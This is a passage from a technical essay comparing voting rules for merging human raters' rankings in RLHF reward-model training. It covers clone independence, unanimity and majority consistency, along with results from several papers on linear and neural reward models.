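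How much duplicates matter depends on why raters disagree. If all raters share one set of rewards and differ only by Bradley–Terry noise, the pooled fit recovers those rewards from enough comparisons, whichever outputs the data contain, so copies do no lasting harm. Much the same holds for the order of outputs in the Mallows model. An output higher in the true ranking does at least as well against any third output as a lower one does, so copies of the third output can't reverse their order. With few raters, chance can still produce a cycle whose outcome depends on a duplicate, but adding raters makes this less likely.

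Adding raters does not remove the effect of near-duplicate outputs when the raters disagree systematically. The simulated raters had stable, conflicting preferences for romance, food or art in a description of Paris, and adding more outputs about restaurants changed which preference the reward model favoured.

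## Which guarantees can be had together

Among the four rules, only instant runoff is clone independent, but it is also the only one that guarantees neither putting a Condorcet winner first nor copying a majority's ranking. The table below lists the guarantees and adds two about outputs that developers withdraw. Independence at the top requires the remaining outputs to keep their order when developers delete the top output of the merged ranking from every rater's ranking, for example because it contains a factual error, and run the rule again. Independence at the bottom requires the same when they delete the last output.

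| Rule | Condorcet winner first | Pairwise majority consistency | Majority-copying | Clone independence | Reinforcement | Independence at the top | Independence at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instant runoff | No | No | No | Yes | Weaker form | No | Yes |
| Coombs | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker form | No | Yes |
| Baldwin | Yes | No | No | No | Weaker form | No | Yes |
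| Pooled Bradley–Terry fit | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Squared Kemeny | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs (no equal margins) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The elimination rules are independent at the bottom, because they drop the last output and carry on with the rest, but not at the top. For the 12 raters who disagreed about length, instant runoff returned BAC, but if the developers withdraw B, C moves above A because seven of the 12 prefer it. Kemeny's rule is independent at both ends. If another order of the remaining outputs disagreed less with the raters, putting the deleted output back in its old place would give a full ranking with less disagreement than the one the rule chose, which is impossible because the rule minimises disagreement. Squared Kemeny is not independent at the bottom. It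 returns BAC for 51 raters with ABC and 49 with BCA, but puts A above B when C is removed.

### Why a points system gets only one guarantee

The three theorems of Freeman and colleagues explain the pattern in the rows for the elimination rules. Among rules that score outputs by their places in the raters' rankings and repeatedly drop the lowest scorer, only instant runoff is clone independent (given two mild conditions), only Coombs' rule always returns a ranking that a majority of raters share, and only Baldwin's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first.

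Therefore, no rule in the family can have two of these guarantees. With three outputs, we can scale any sensible points system so that first place earns 1 point, second place earns t points and last place earns 0, where t is between 0 and 1 inclusive. Instant runoff sets t to 0, Baldwin's rule to 1/2 and Coombs' rule to 1.

Majority-copying requires the rule to return ABC when a share s of the raters, slightly more than half, submit ABC and the rest submit CAB. C earns 1 − s points per rater and B earns t × s. If t is below 1, B has fewer points than C whenever s is close enough to a half, so the rule drops B first and fails to copy ABC. The only value that ensures the rule always drops C first is t = 1.

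Suppose about half of the raters prefer output W to each rival. If half submit AWB and half BWA, W averages t and each rival 1/2, so the rule drops W whenever t is below 1/2. If WAB, WBA, ABW and BAW are equally common, W averages 1/2 and each rival 1/4 + t/2, so the rule drops W whenever t is above 1/2. In either case, adding one rater who puts W first makes W the Condorcet winner, but in a large enough group the rule still drops it. For the Condorcet guarantee, t = 1/2 is therefore the only value these cases don't rule out.

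The argument about clones needs more outputs. Duplicating A pushes each output a rater ranks below A down one place and leaves those above A where they were. Two outputs with equal points can then end up with different points unless all places between first and last earn the same, so only first and last places can matter. Penalising last places fails because duplicates split the penalty, which is how a copy of C reached first place under Coombs' rule. Rewarding last places is compatible with clone independence, but such a rule would keep an output that every rater puts last. Freeman and colleagues exclude it by requiring that, when all raters give the same ranking, that ranking be among the results.

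Freeman and colleagues' clone theorem concerns complete rankings. If a developer cares only about which output comes first, another points system might also be clone independent, though the researchers know of none.

Another fault of all the rules in this family, which Smith proved in 1973, is that moving an output up in some raters' rankings can move it down in the result. Suppose 17 raters submit 6 ABC, 2 BAC, 4 BCA and 5 CAB. Instant runoff drops C, and A beats B by 11–6. If the two BAC raters then move A to the top and submit ABC, B has only four first places left, so the rule drops B and C beats A by 9–8. Kemeny's rule can't demote its top output when raters move it up, because each such move reduces the current ranking's total pairwise disagreements with the raters by at least as much as any other ranking's.

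### Rules that have all three

The conflict comes from the points, not from elimination itself. Freeman and colleagues describe a rule called nested runoff, which also drops one output at a time but chooses it through an inner contest. This contest repeatedly sets aside the output with the fewest last places until one remains, and the rule drops that one. They prove that nested runoff is clone independent. It also has the other two guarantees. If more than half of the raters put X last, X always has the most last places in the inner contest, so the rule drops it. The rule therefore drops outputs from the bottom of a majority's ranking upwards, as Coombs' rule does. It never drops a Condorcet winner, because the output it drops cannot have a majority over its final opponent in the inner contest.

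Nested runoff still lacks pairwise majority consistency. Reversing the 12 raters' rankings gives five of BCA, four of ACB and three of ABC, so the pairwise majorities produce the ranking ABC. The inner contest eliminates C and then A, leaving B, so the rule ranks B last and returns ACB.

Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule also satisfy pairwise majority consistency. Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it contradicts those already kept. Schulze's rule uses chains of majorities, such as X over Z and Z over Y. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.

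Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, point out that both rules keep every majority that is not part of a cycle. If there is no cycle, they therefore return the majorities' ranking. They also put a Condorcet winner first, since an output that loses to no other output can't be in a cycle.

Adding clones of an output leaves the strongest chains as strong as before, because all copies have the same margins against everything else, so a chain that passes through two copies can skip one without getting weaker. A similar argument works for ranked pairs if no two margins in the original profile are equal. When margins are equal, the result can depend on which majority the rule processes first. Freeman and colleagues note that the only version of ranked pairs that treats all outputs alike returns every ranking some tie-break would produce, and that this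 version is not clone independent. This limitation matters for a small jury. With five raters, every margin is 1, 3 or 5, so the six margins among four outputs cannot all be different.

### What ranked pairs and Schulze's rule give up

Neither ranked pairs nor Schulze's rule satisfies reinforcement. Conitzer and Sandholm's counterexample shows this for ranked pairs, and the following margins show it for Schulze's rule. A negative margin means that the majority has the opposite preference.

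| Pair | First jury | Second jury | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| A over C | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| A over D | −5 | 7 | 2 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B over D | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| C over D | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Schulze's result | BACD | BACD | ABCD |

In the first jury, a majority prefers A to B by 3. But B beats D by 7 and D beats A by 5, which makes a chain of strength 5 from B to A, so Schulze's rule puts B first. The second jury's majorities give the ranking B, A, C, D with no cycle. When the juries are combined, D no longer beats A, which breaks the chain, and the rule ranks A above B even though it ranked A below B for each jury separately.

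The first jury also shows that Schulze's rule is not independent at the bottom. The rule returns BACD, but removing last-placed D changes the order of the others to ABC, as the majorities prefer. BACD also places B directly above A although a majority prefers A, so swapping the two would satisfy more raters without affecting any other pair. Ranked pairs returns ABCD here.

Ranked pairs can move an output below another because of new raters who prefer it to that other output. Suppose B beats C and D by 20 each, C beats D by 10, A beats B by 8, C beats A by 6 and D beats A by 4. The rule considers the largest margins first, so it keeps A over B, discards the two smaller majorities against A because they would create cycles, and returns ABCD. Then two raters who both rank the outputs BCAD are added. C's margin over A rises to 8 and A's margin over B falls to 6, so the rule keeps C over A and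 discards A over B. It now returns BCDA, which puts A below D although both new raters prefer A to D. Ding and colleagues propose the general principle that a new rater who prefers X to Y should never cause Y to overtake X, and report that both ranked pairs and Schulze's rule violate it.

### Majorities against shares

Pairwise majority consistency also rules out sharing influence, because it implies majority-copying. As with Kemeny's rule, if more than half of the raters share a ranking, they are a majority on every pair, so the pairwise majorities form exactly that ranking and the rule must return it.

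The reverse does not hold; Coombs' rule is a counterexample. Any rule that returns the ranking a majority submits fails Lederer's proportional standard when 60 raters submit ABC and 40 submit CBA, so a developer has to choose between following the majority's ranking and meeting that standard.

A rule that only has to satisfy the Condorcet guarantee can give the smaller group more influence. The ranking ACB, for example, puts the Condorcet winner first and agrees with the 40 that C belongs above B. A developer could therefore let the majority pick the top output and divide influence over the lower places, although the smaller group may reasonably think that only the top place matters.

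### Why reinforcement leads to Kemeny's rule

Lederer and colleagues cite Young and Levenglick's 1978 theorem that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies reinforcement, equal treatment of outputs and a Condorcet axiom. Under this Condorcet axiom, the rule may never put Y directly above X in the merged ranking if a majority prefers X to Y. If the raters split evenly between two adjacent outputs, swapping them must give another permitted ranking. Without ties, the axiom implies pairwise majority consistency, because when the majority preferences contain no cycle, only the majority's own ranking agrees with them on every adjacent pair.

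A rough argument shows why only Kemeny's rule remains. Reinforcement favours rules that add up points, with each rater giving some points to every possible merged ranking. Suppose two merged rankings differ only in the order of two neighbours, X and Y. The ranking with X above Y must beat the other exactly when more raters prefer X to Y, so each rater must add a fixed amount to the point difference between the rankings if they prefer X, or subtract it if they prefer Y. Any ranking can be turned into any other by swapping neighbours, so the points count pairwise disagreements, as Kemeny's rule does.

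The theorem also rules out combining clone independence with reinforcement and the Condorcet axiom. Only one rule satisfies both of those axioms, and under that rule, adding a copy of B moved A from last place to first.

In 1988, Young found another set of axioms that only Kemeny's rule satisfies. Boehmer and colleagues report that it is the only rule that treats all raters and outputs alike, respects unanimity, satisfies reinforcement and is independent at both the top and the bottom. None of these axioms refers to majorities, so a developer could accept them all because they seem orderly and still end up with a rule that lets 51% of the raters decide every pair.

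### The weaker form of reinforcement

The early version of the paper by Boehmer and colleagues mistakenly claims that all the elimination rules, including instant runoff, satisfy reinforcement. Lederer proves that every such rule fails it, and notes that the later journal version reports the failure without explaining the change. The rules do satisfy quasi-reinforcement, which means that if every result for one jury is also a result for another, the combined jury gets exactly the first jury's results.

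For the earlier six-rater juries, instant runoff could produce BCA only with the first jury and CBA only with the second, but it could produce either ranking when the juries were combined. This is because A still ties for last in the combined jury, and once A is eliminated, B and C tie with six raters each.

Lederer considers the difference negligible in practice because the two forms coincide whenever one of the juries has a single result. That is reasonable for large electorates, but ties are so common under instant runoff in small juries that it may rarely give a single result.

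Lederer also describes a way to restore full reinforcement, which is to choose the ranking that minimises the sum of the alternatives' scores at elimination. Kemeny's rule does this with Borda scores, and using first-place counts instead gives a rule related to instant runoff. These rules keep independence at the bottom but require a search through the possible rankings.

### Where Arrow's theorem fits

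Independence at the top, independence at the bottom and clone independence each require part of what Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. Arrow's condition says that the order of X and Y in the result may depend only on how each rater orders X and Y. Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more outputs, the only rules that satisfy both this condition and unanimity are dictatorships, which always copy the same rater's ranking.

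A rule that follows the majority when there are two outputs cannot also satisfy full independence. If three raters rank the outputs ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Full independence would make the rule follow the majority on each pair even when the third output is present, but no ranking can follow all three majorities.

Ding and colleagues relay Holliday and Pacuit's argument that the condition is too strong. When a majority prefers A to B and no cycle connects them, that majority is a good reason to rank A higher. But when majorities also prefer B to C and C to A, there is also a case against A, and a rule should be allowed to take it into account.

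Arrow's theorem shows that every reasonable rule loses some independence, but not how much. Ranked pairs keeps all three partial conditions when margins differ, and Kemeny's rule keeps two of them and also satisfies reinforcement. The pooled fit keeps none of the three, so Arrow's theorem does little to justify the fit's sensitivity to which outputs are in the data.

### What singles out the elimination rules

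Freeman and colleagues derive their family of rules from the axiom that if two groups both put some output last, the combined group must put last exactly those outputs that both groups put last. Lederer finds it hard to see why anyone would want this axiom, and instead characterises instant runoff and Coombs' rule by conditions close to those for Kemeny's rule. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* lists older characterisations of both rules as methods for choosing a winner.

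Each row of the following table identifies one rule. All three also assume equal treatment of raters and outputs, and continuity.

| Rule | Reinforcement | Independence | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Full | Top and bottom | Faithfulness |
| Instant runoff | Weaker form | Bottom | Minority protection |
| Coombs | Weaker form | Bottom | Faithfulness, suffix-stability |

Faithfulness means that with a single rater, the rule returns that rater's ranking. Suffix-stability means that if a result ends in DE, and raters only reorder outputs that they rank above both D and E, some result must still end in DE. Coombs' rule has this property because it counts only last places.

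Lederer concludes that instant runoff and Coombs' rule are serious alternatives to Kemeny's, since they share most of its foundations. Those shared foundations give a developer little help in choosing between Kemeny's rule and instant runoff. The developer has to weigh the full reinforcement and independence at the top that Kemeny's rule provides against the protection instant runoff gives to an output that a minority likes best. The choice depends on whether the minority is mistaken or wants something different.

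Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, characterise Baldwin's rule without assuming the Condorcet guarantee. They require equal treatment of outputs, independence at the bottom, and a complete tie when raters split evenly on every pair, and they forbid putting a single rater's favourite last. Only a version of Baldwin's rule that drops tied outputs together satisfies all four axioms, so the Condorcet guarantee follows from them.

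They also characterise Nanson's rule, which in each round removes every output whose Borda score is average or lower. It satisfies only a weaker version of the axiom about last places, and it puts last any output that ties with every other output. Among rules that repeatedly remove the outputs with the lowest Borda scores and always rank a Condorcet winner first, Baldwin's removes the fewest outputs per round and Nanson's removes the most.

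To illustrate the disputed axiom, Goto and Nakada imagine a town deciding whether to add a lift to its office, add stairs or do nothing. Wheelchair users want the lift and rank stairs and doing nothing equally, while everyone else prefers the lift to stairs and stairs to doing nothing. The axiom requires the town to rank doing nothing last, below stairs. Goto and Nakada acknowledge the objection that stairs alone would exclude wheelchair users, so the town might reasonably treat stairs and doing nothing as equally bad. The axiom lets one group's preference break the other group's tie, which is harmless if the groups differ by chance but questionable if they have different needs.

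### Small changes and false rankings

Kemeny's rule has the most guarantees of the four, but its result can change drastically when one rater makes a small change. Suppose three raters submit ABCD, three submit DABC, two submit CBDA and one submits CDBA. Kemeny's rule returns ABCD, which has 22 disagreements to DABC's 23. If one of the ABCD raters swaps the last two outputs to submit ABDC, the totals are reversed, so the rule returns DABC and D moves from last to first. Lederer reports a more extreme example from Eberl and Lederer (2026), *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, where a single swap at the bottom of one rater's ranking almost reverses the whole result.

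This is a practical worry because raters can order their lower choices carelessly, as Phung and Hamel describe. Instant runoff is safer in one respect, because if raters only reorder outputs that they rank below everything in the top part of a result, at least one result still has the same top part. Kemeny's rule violates this condition in the nine-rater example, since the rater who changed the ranking put both C and D below A. But the jump requires a near tie, which developers can detect by comparing the best few totals before they use the ranking.

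Raters can also exploit such sensitivity. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can bring the result closer to their true ranking, in swap distance, by submitting a false one. Eberl and Lederer prove that with four outputs and three or more raters, no rule with pairwise majority consistency is strategyproof. With three outputs, Kemeny's rule is strategyproof if it breaks ties suitably. They also prove that with five or more outputs and an even number of raters, no rule that treats raters alike and respects unanimity is strategyproof. A computer search found this second proof, and a separate proof-checking program verified it.

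Strategyproofness is therefore of little use for choosing between the rules in the table. Freeman and colleagues count it in favour of instant runoff that finding a successful lie is NP-hard, but that offers little protection in a small jury. A rater who knew how the others had ranked nine outputs could try all 362,880 possible rankings.

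## What survives in a trained reward model

A reward model has to score outputs that no rater has seen, so it computes rewards from features of the text, using the same calculation for every prompt. It may therefore be unable to reproduce the ranking that a merging rule returns, and guarantees that hold for the ranking may not hold for the rewards.

### Rewards built from features

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of an output's features and training can change only the weights. The features are numbers that in practice would come from a language model's internal representation of the text. Ge and colleagues assume that each rater also ranks outputs by a weighted sum of these features, using their own unobserved weights. They call the task of merging such rankings linear social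 choice, and they require the merged ranking to be one that some set of weights can produce.

Majorities don't always agree on such a ranking. Suppose outputs A, B and C each have one of three qualities in full and none of the others, and D has a third of each. Three raters care mostly about different qualities:

| Rater | Weights | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.43 | ADBC |
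| 2 | 0.2, 1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.43 | BDAC |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 | CDAB |

D beats every other output by two raters to one, and the majorities form the ranking DABC, which Kemeny's rule returns. But D's reward is the average of the other three rewards whatever the weights, so D can't come first. Instant runoff puts D last, which is impossible for the same reason. Ge and colleagues give a similar example with seven outputs. They therefore weaken pairwise majority consistency, so that a rule must return the majorities' ranking only if some weights can produce it.

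This limit will seldom matter for a single prompt. Eight features are enough to put nine outputs in any order, unless some output is an exact blend of others, as D is here. Real reward models have thousands of features. The limit matters more across prompts, because they all share the same weights. InstructGPT's comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts with at least four outputs each, which makes almost 100,000 separate reward gaps to fit.

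### Reversing a preference that all raters share

Without limits on the rewards, the pooled Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity, because an output that every rater prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum, the fit can violate unanimity, as can almost any other method that adds up a convex penalty for each disagreement with a rater. Their proof uses six outputs, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that four are enough.

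This example uses their construction with invented scores. Three raters judge only by helpfulness and submit the ranking ABDC. A fourth judges only by safety and submits DCBA. D scores slightly higher than C on both helpfulness and safety, so all four raters rank D above C.

| Output | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 20 | 1.33 |
| B | 90 | 40 | 0.90 |
| C | 40 | 90 | 0 |
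| D | 41 | 91 | −0.03 |

The best fit gives helpfulness a weight of about −0.004 per point and safety a weight of −0.022. Both weights are negative, so the fit ranks D below C.

This happens because rankings don't record the size of a difference. Three out of four raters prefer A to B, just as three out of four prefer B to C, so the fit needs a sizeable gap between A and B. But A is only two points more helpful than B. The only large difference between them is that A is 20 points less safe, so the fit produces the gap by rewarding low safety. The comparison between D and C counts against rewarding low safety, but those two outputs are so similar that the comparison has little influence on the weights.

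The weights that produce a negligible gap of 0.03 between two nearly identical outputs can produce a larger error when they score new outputs. If one new output scores 50 on both counts and another scores 80 on both, all four raters would prefer the second, but its reward is 0.78 lower, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that only 31% of raters would prefer it.

In the example, the fit also violates pairwise majority consistency and majority-copying, since three of the four raters submitted ABDC and the fit returns ABCD. The pooled fit can violate both axioms even when the rewards are unrestricted. If the reward is restricted to a weighted sum, the fit can also violate unanimity.

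The raters in my example always choose consistently, even when the difference is only two points of helpfulness. Real raters probably wouldn't, and a nearly even split between A and B would make the fitted gap between them small. The theorem therefore shows that training can reverse a unanimous preference, but not how often it does.

### A single rater and two near-duplicates

Hollender and Kraiczy also show that a weighted-sum reward can go wrong even with a single, consistent rater, if training limits the size of the weights. Suppose each output has two features, which the rater weights 0.5 and 1. A is at (1, 0), B is at (0, 0), and C, a near-duplicate of B, is at (−0.1, 0.1). The rater values A at 0.5, C at 0.05 and B at 0, and so ranks them A, C, B.

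Now require the squares of the reward model's weights to add up to 1. Scaled to that length, the rater's own weights are about 0.45 and 0.89. The best fit instead uses about 1.00 and 0.06:

| Pair | Gap with the rater's weights | Loss | Gap with the best fit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| A over C | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| C over B | 0.04 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.74 |
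| Total | | 1.68 | | 1.34 |

The loss is −ln of the probability the formula gives the rater's choice. Ranking C and B in the wrong order adds only 0.07 to the loss, because they are so close that no permitted weights could separate them by much. Widening A's lead over both lowers it by about 0.40. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on weights to a budget, which training uses mostly on comparisons between outputs that are far apart.

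Without the limit, training could keep increasing the rater's weights, and all three losses would shrink towards zero. With several raters, disagreement can have much the same effect as an explicit limit, because a large gap on a disputed pair raises the loss by making the choices of the raters on the losing side very improbable.

The single-rater case applies to the jury proposal because merging a jury's rankings before training gives the reward model one consistent ranking for each prompt, as a single rater would. Kemeny's rule might put C above B because every juror does, but a reward model with a penalty on its weights could still put B above C.

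### Merging within the limits of the model

One repair could be to penalise the reward model only when it goes against a majority, whatever the majority's size. Ge and colleagues prove that this satisfies the weakened form of pairwise majority consistency for practically any loss that never decreases as the error grows. In the example with helpfulness and safety, it would return ABDC.

Unanimity can still fail. When rewards are weighted sums, no rule that uses only the majority winner of each pair can guarantee it. The proof has nine outputs and five raters. One output, like D in the first example, beats all the others by majority, but no weights can put it first, so the rule must rank some other output above it. For each output that the rule might choose, Ge and colleagues construct five rankings that produce the same majorities, but in which every rater prefers the majority winner to that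 output. Because the majorities are the same, the rule would still choose that output and violate unanimity.

Kemeny's rule also stops satisfying unanimity if developers restrict it to rankings that some weights can produce. In Ge and colleagues' example, six raters rank 20 outputs, which fall into one pair and six groups of three. The features make it impossible to follow the majority in all seven groups at once. Reversing the pair adds six disagreements, because all six raters agree on it. Reversing a group of three adds 12, because on each of its three pairs five raters disagree with the new order and only one disagreed with the old order. The restricted rule therefore reverses the unanimous preference, because that adds the fewest disagreements.

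Kemeny's rule, restricted to rankings the reward model can express, still satisfies the weakened form of pairwise majority consistency. If two groups separately produce the same ranking, combining them also still produces that ranking. But the rule loses this consistency between groups if developers also require it to respect unanimity. The restricted rule therefore doesn't keep all of Kemeny's guarantees together, even when developers search directly for the best expressible ranking.

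Ge and colleagues' own solution starts from Copeland's rule, which ranks outputs by how many others they beat by majority. They call their version leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, another name for unanimity:

1. Consider only weights that respect every unanimous preference. Some always exist, since each rater's own weights do.
2. Among the outputs that such weights can put first, choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
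3. Keep that output first and fill the second place in the same way, then the third, and so on.

In the example with three qualities, D has a Copeland score of 3, A has 2, B has 1 and C has 0. D can't come first, so A does. D can then come second, and the resulting ranking is ADBC, which goes against just one majority.

The rule satisfies unanimity and the weakened form of pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks an output first if more than half of the raters do, and keeps its top output first when a rater moves that output up. However, the rule can give two groups of raters the same ranking, then give a different ranking when the groups are combined. The ordinary Copeland rule also has this flaw.

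Checking whether an output can take the next place requires solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers handle well. Ranking nine outputs takes at most 45 linear programs. But the guarantees hold only for outputs included in the calculation, and developers need one set of weights for all prompts, so guarantees for every prompt would require putting all the outputs into one calculation. InstructGPT's prompts had at least 132,000 outputs in total, which could require almost nine billion linear programs. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and don't claim that it would outperform ordinary training.

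### Larger reward models

A weighted sum of fixed features is a crude reward model, so Hollender and Kraiczy tested whether two more flexible kinds would solve the problem. They still assumed that each rater uses a weighted sum.

The first kind of reward is a polynomial in the features, which can include squares, products and higher powers up to some fixed degree. For every degree, there is a profile on which the best fit violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The construction needs only three raters and two features. It uses d(d+1) + 2 outputs for degree d, which is four for a weighted sum (degree 1), eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

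The proof starts with two outputs at the same point and works out the best rewards for all the outputs. It places the other outputs so that a weighted sum is the only polynomial of the permitted degree that produces those rewards exactly. It then moves one of the two matching outputs very slightly in a direction that every rater likes but in which the reward falls. The best fit changes only a little, so it ranks the improved output lower.

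The second kind is a neural network with one hidden layer, which combines the outputs of simple units, each flat on one side of a line and sloping on the other. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, for any fixed number of units that is two or more, unanimity can fail when training keeps the network's parameters within a suitable bound. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the networks behind language models.

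These theorems concern worst cases for a model of fixed size. The neural network construction uses 27 outputs for a network with two units and about 1.5 million for one with 100. For any given dataset of distinct outputs, a large enough network can give every output the reward it would get from an unrestricted fit. A bigger reward model therefore makes such reversals harder to construct, but they remain possible at any fixed size.

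*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish outputs, and the other from majority cycles and similar patterns that no rewards can match. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they expose more conflicts. In experiments with synthetic data, two sentence encoders and three preference datasets (Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench), an intermediate number of features often gave the lowest total loss.

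The higher losses with many features probably come from how the models were trained. A model with more features can always ignore the extra ones, so its best possible fit is never worse. In the paper's example, three outputs form a cycle with majorities of two thirds. Features that can't distinguish two of the outputs hide part of the cycle, and fuller features expose it, but the best fit gives all three outputs equal rewards either way. The higher losses therefore don't show that developers should hide disagreement by using poorer features.

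### Better-spread comparisons

Developers also control which outputs raters compare. If each rater scores outputs by a weighted sum of their features, the rater's choice between two outputs depends only on the difference between their features. Hollender and Kraiczy extend unanimity to every possible difference, including those missing from the data. If all raters would prefer a given change in features, the reward must increase with that change.

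They prove that this holds when the arrows have the same length and point equally often in all directions. The result covers any convex loss that never decreases as the error grows, under some mild technical conditions, and requires at least two raters whose weights point in different directions. With perfectly even data, the loss for one rater depends only on the size of the reward model's weights and their angle to the rater's weights. If the fitted weights went against a change that all raters like, turning them towards that change without altering their size could reduce their angle to every rater's weights at once. That would lower the total loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

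Evenly distributed data does not restore pairwise majority consistency. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss shows that, by symmetry, the fitted weights must point in the average direction of the raters' weights, with each rater counting equally. If 60% of raters care only about one feature and 40% only about another, the fitted weights are in the ratio 60 to 40, whereas the majority would ignore the second feature. The fit sides with the larger group on about 63% of the directions on which the groups disagree.

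This comes close to proportional influence, which is an advantage if the groups want different things. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether pairwise majority consistency is desirable here, because it would make the reward jump from one group's weights to the other's when a group's share of the raters passes 50%. But influence becomes less proportional as the groups become more opposed. If the two sets of weights were 150 degrees apart instead of 90, the group with 60% of the raters would win on about 74% of the disputed directions, and if the weights were exactly opposite, it would win on all of them.

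Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail if the directions are even but the lengths vary slightly with direction. Developers can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each arrow before they calculate the loss. Even directions are much harder to achieve with thousands of features, because language models produce some kinds of difference far more often than others. Developers could give rare directions more weight or collect more comparisons, but nobody has worked out how many comparisons would be enough. The result would also depend on the chosen features, as it does when the likelihood is reweighted to handle duplicates.

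### One label for each pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice even though reward training violates most of the axioms that voting theorists consider basic. They answer that developers usually collect only one label for each pair of outputs, and they prove that reward training on such data satisfies pairwise majority consistency and puts a Condorcet winner first.

When every pair of outputs has exactly one label, an output's Borda score is the number of outputs it beats. An output that beats all the others has the highest possible score, and if the labels form a ranking, the scores order the outputs the same way. Borda's rule and Copeland's rule are equivalent on such data.

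But the "majority" on each pair is then a single rater. Suppose 60% of all raters would prefer output A to each of three others. If a different rater labels each pair, there is only about a 22% chance (0.6³) that all three choose A and the labels show it to be the Condorcet winner. If one rater ranks all the outputs for a prompt, as InstructGPT's raters did, the guarantee means only that the reward model copies that rater. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the property is largely a by-product of saving money on labels.

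The theorem also assumes that training can set each output's reward separately. A real reward model shares its weights between prompts, so labels from different raters on similar outputs affect one another. If 60% of raters want short answers, about 60% of the labels across many prompts will favour brevity, even though each pair has only one label. The model then has to average the raters' preferences much as a pooled fit would. The theorem therefore does little to weaken the conclusions of Ge and colleagues or of Hollender and Kraiczy, whose theorems concern this sharing of weights.

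When several raters label the same pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their labels with the majority's choice before training. This method, which they call Copeland RLHF, is the same majority vote that Zhang and colleagues describe as standard practice. If each output can have its own reward, the method satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks any Condorcet winner first. When 51 raters submit ABC and 49 submit BCA, it changes the result from BAC to ABC. If rewards must be weighted sums, the theorems of Ge and colleagues imply that the method still satisfies the weakened form of pairwise majority consistency but can't guarantee unanimity.

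Majority labels also discard the margins. In the 23-rater cycle, where the margins were 1, 3 and 7 votes, each output beats one rival and loses to the other, so Copeland RLHF gives all three the same reward. Kemeny's rule uses the margins and returns the ranking BCA.

### What developers would have to collect

Every method in this comparison except the ordinary pooled fit needs several raters to judge the same outputs, but their other requirements differ.

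| Method | Judgements needed for each prompt | Must developers know who made which? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry fit | Any comparisons | No |
| Copeland RLHF | The majority's choice on each pair | No |
| Leximax Copeland | The majority's choice on each pair, and which choices are unanimous | No |
| Kemeny, Baldwin | The number of raters on each side of every pair | No |
| Instant runoff, Coombs, Squared Kemeny | A full ranking from each rater | Yes |

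Rater identities are useful even where the table has "No". Developers need them to weight raters by age or reliability, to repeat questions and to find groups with different values. Identities can also help fill in incomplete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest fitting a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons and using them to predict the rater's full ranking. A merging rule could then run on the predicted rankings. The method requires far fewer features than a reward model normally uses, because 50 comparisons from one rater aren't enough to estimate thousands of weights.

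If a jury of five people ranks the outputs for every prompt, a budget that would cover 33,000 prompts with one person ranking each covers only 6,600. The reward model then learns from more reliable information about fewer kinds of prompt, and it is unclear whether reliability or variety matters more for its judgement of new outputs.

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest a jury made up of written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Complete data are easy to collect because a language model can judge every pair by every principle. Unanimity is also more useful with three principles than with 100 people, who will seldom all agree. However, such a jury represents conflicts between criteria but not between people, and someone still has to decide how much each principle counts.

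### From a merged ranking to rewards

Kemeny's rule and the elimination rules return an order, but training also requires gaps between the rewards. The simplest approach is to split the merged ranking into pairs and train on them as if one rater had submitted it. The size of the gaps then depends mostly on how training limits large rewards.

In the necklace example, 60 raters prefer the short output and 40 prefer the long one. The pooled fit gives a reward gap of 0.41. Merging leaves a single label in favour of the short output, so the best-fitting gap is infinite unless something limits it. If developers add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards, the gap is about 2.1 when λ is 0.1 and about 3.9 when λ is 0.01. The 60–40 split no longer affects it. Since the gap determines how strongly later training pushes the language model towards the short output, the choice of λ now determines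 how much the 40 raters' preference counts.

Developers could instead assign a fixed reward to each place in the merged ranking, such as 2, 1 and 0 for three outputs, and train the model to predict those rewards. This makes the gaps between rewards predictable, but a narrow win and a unanimous one produce the same gap. They could also take the order from the merged ranking and the gaps from the raters' margins, but they would then need a rule for pairs on which the merged ranking goes against the majority.

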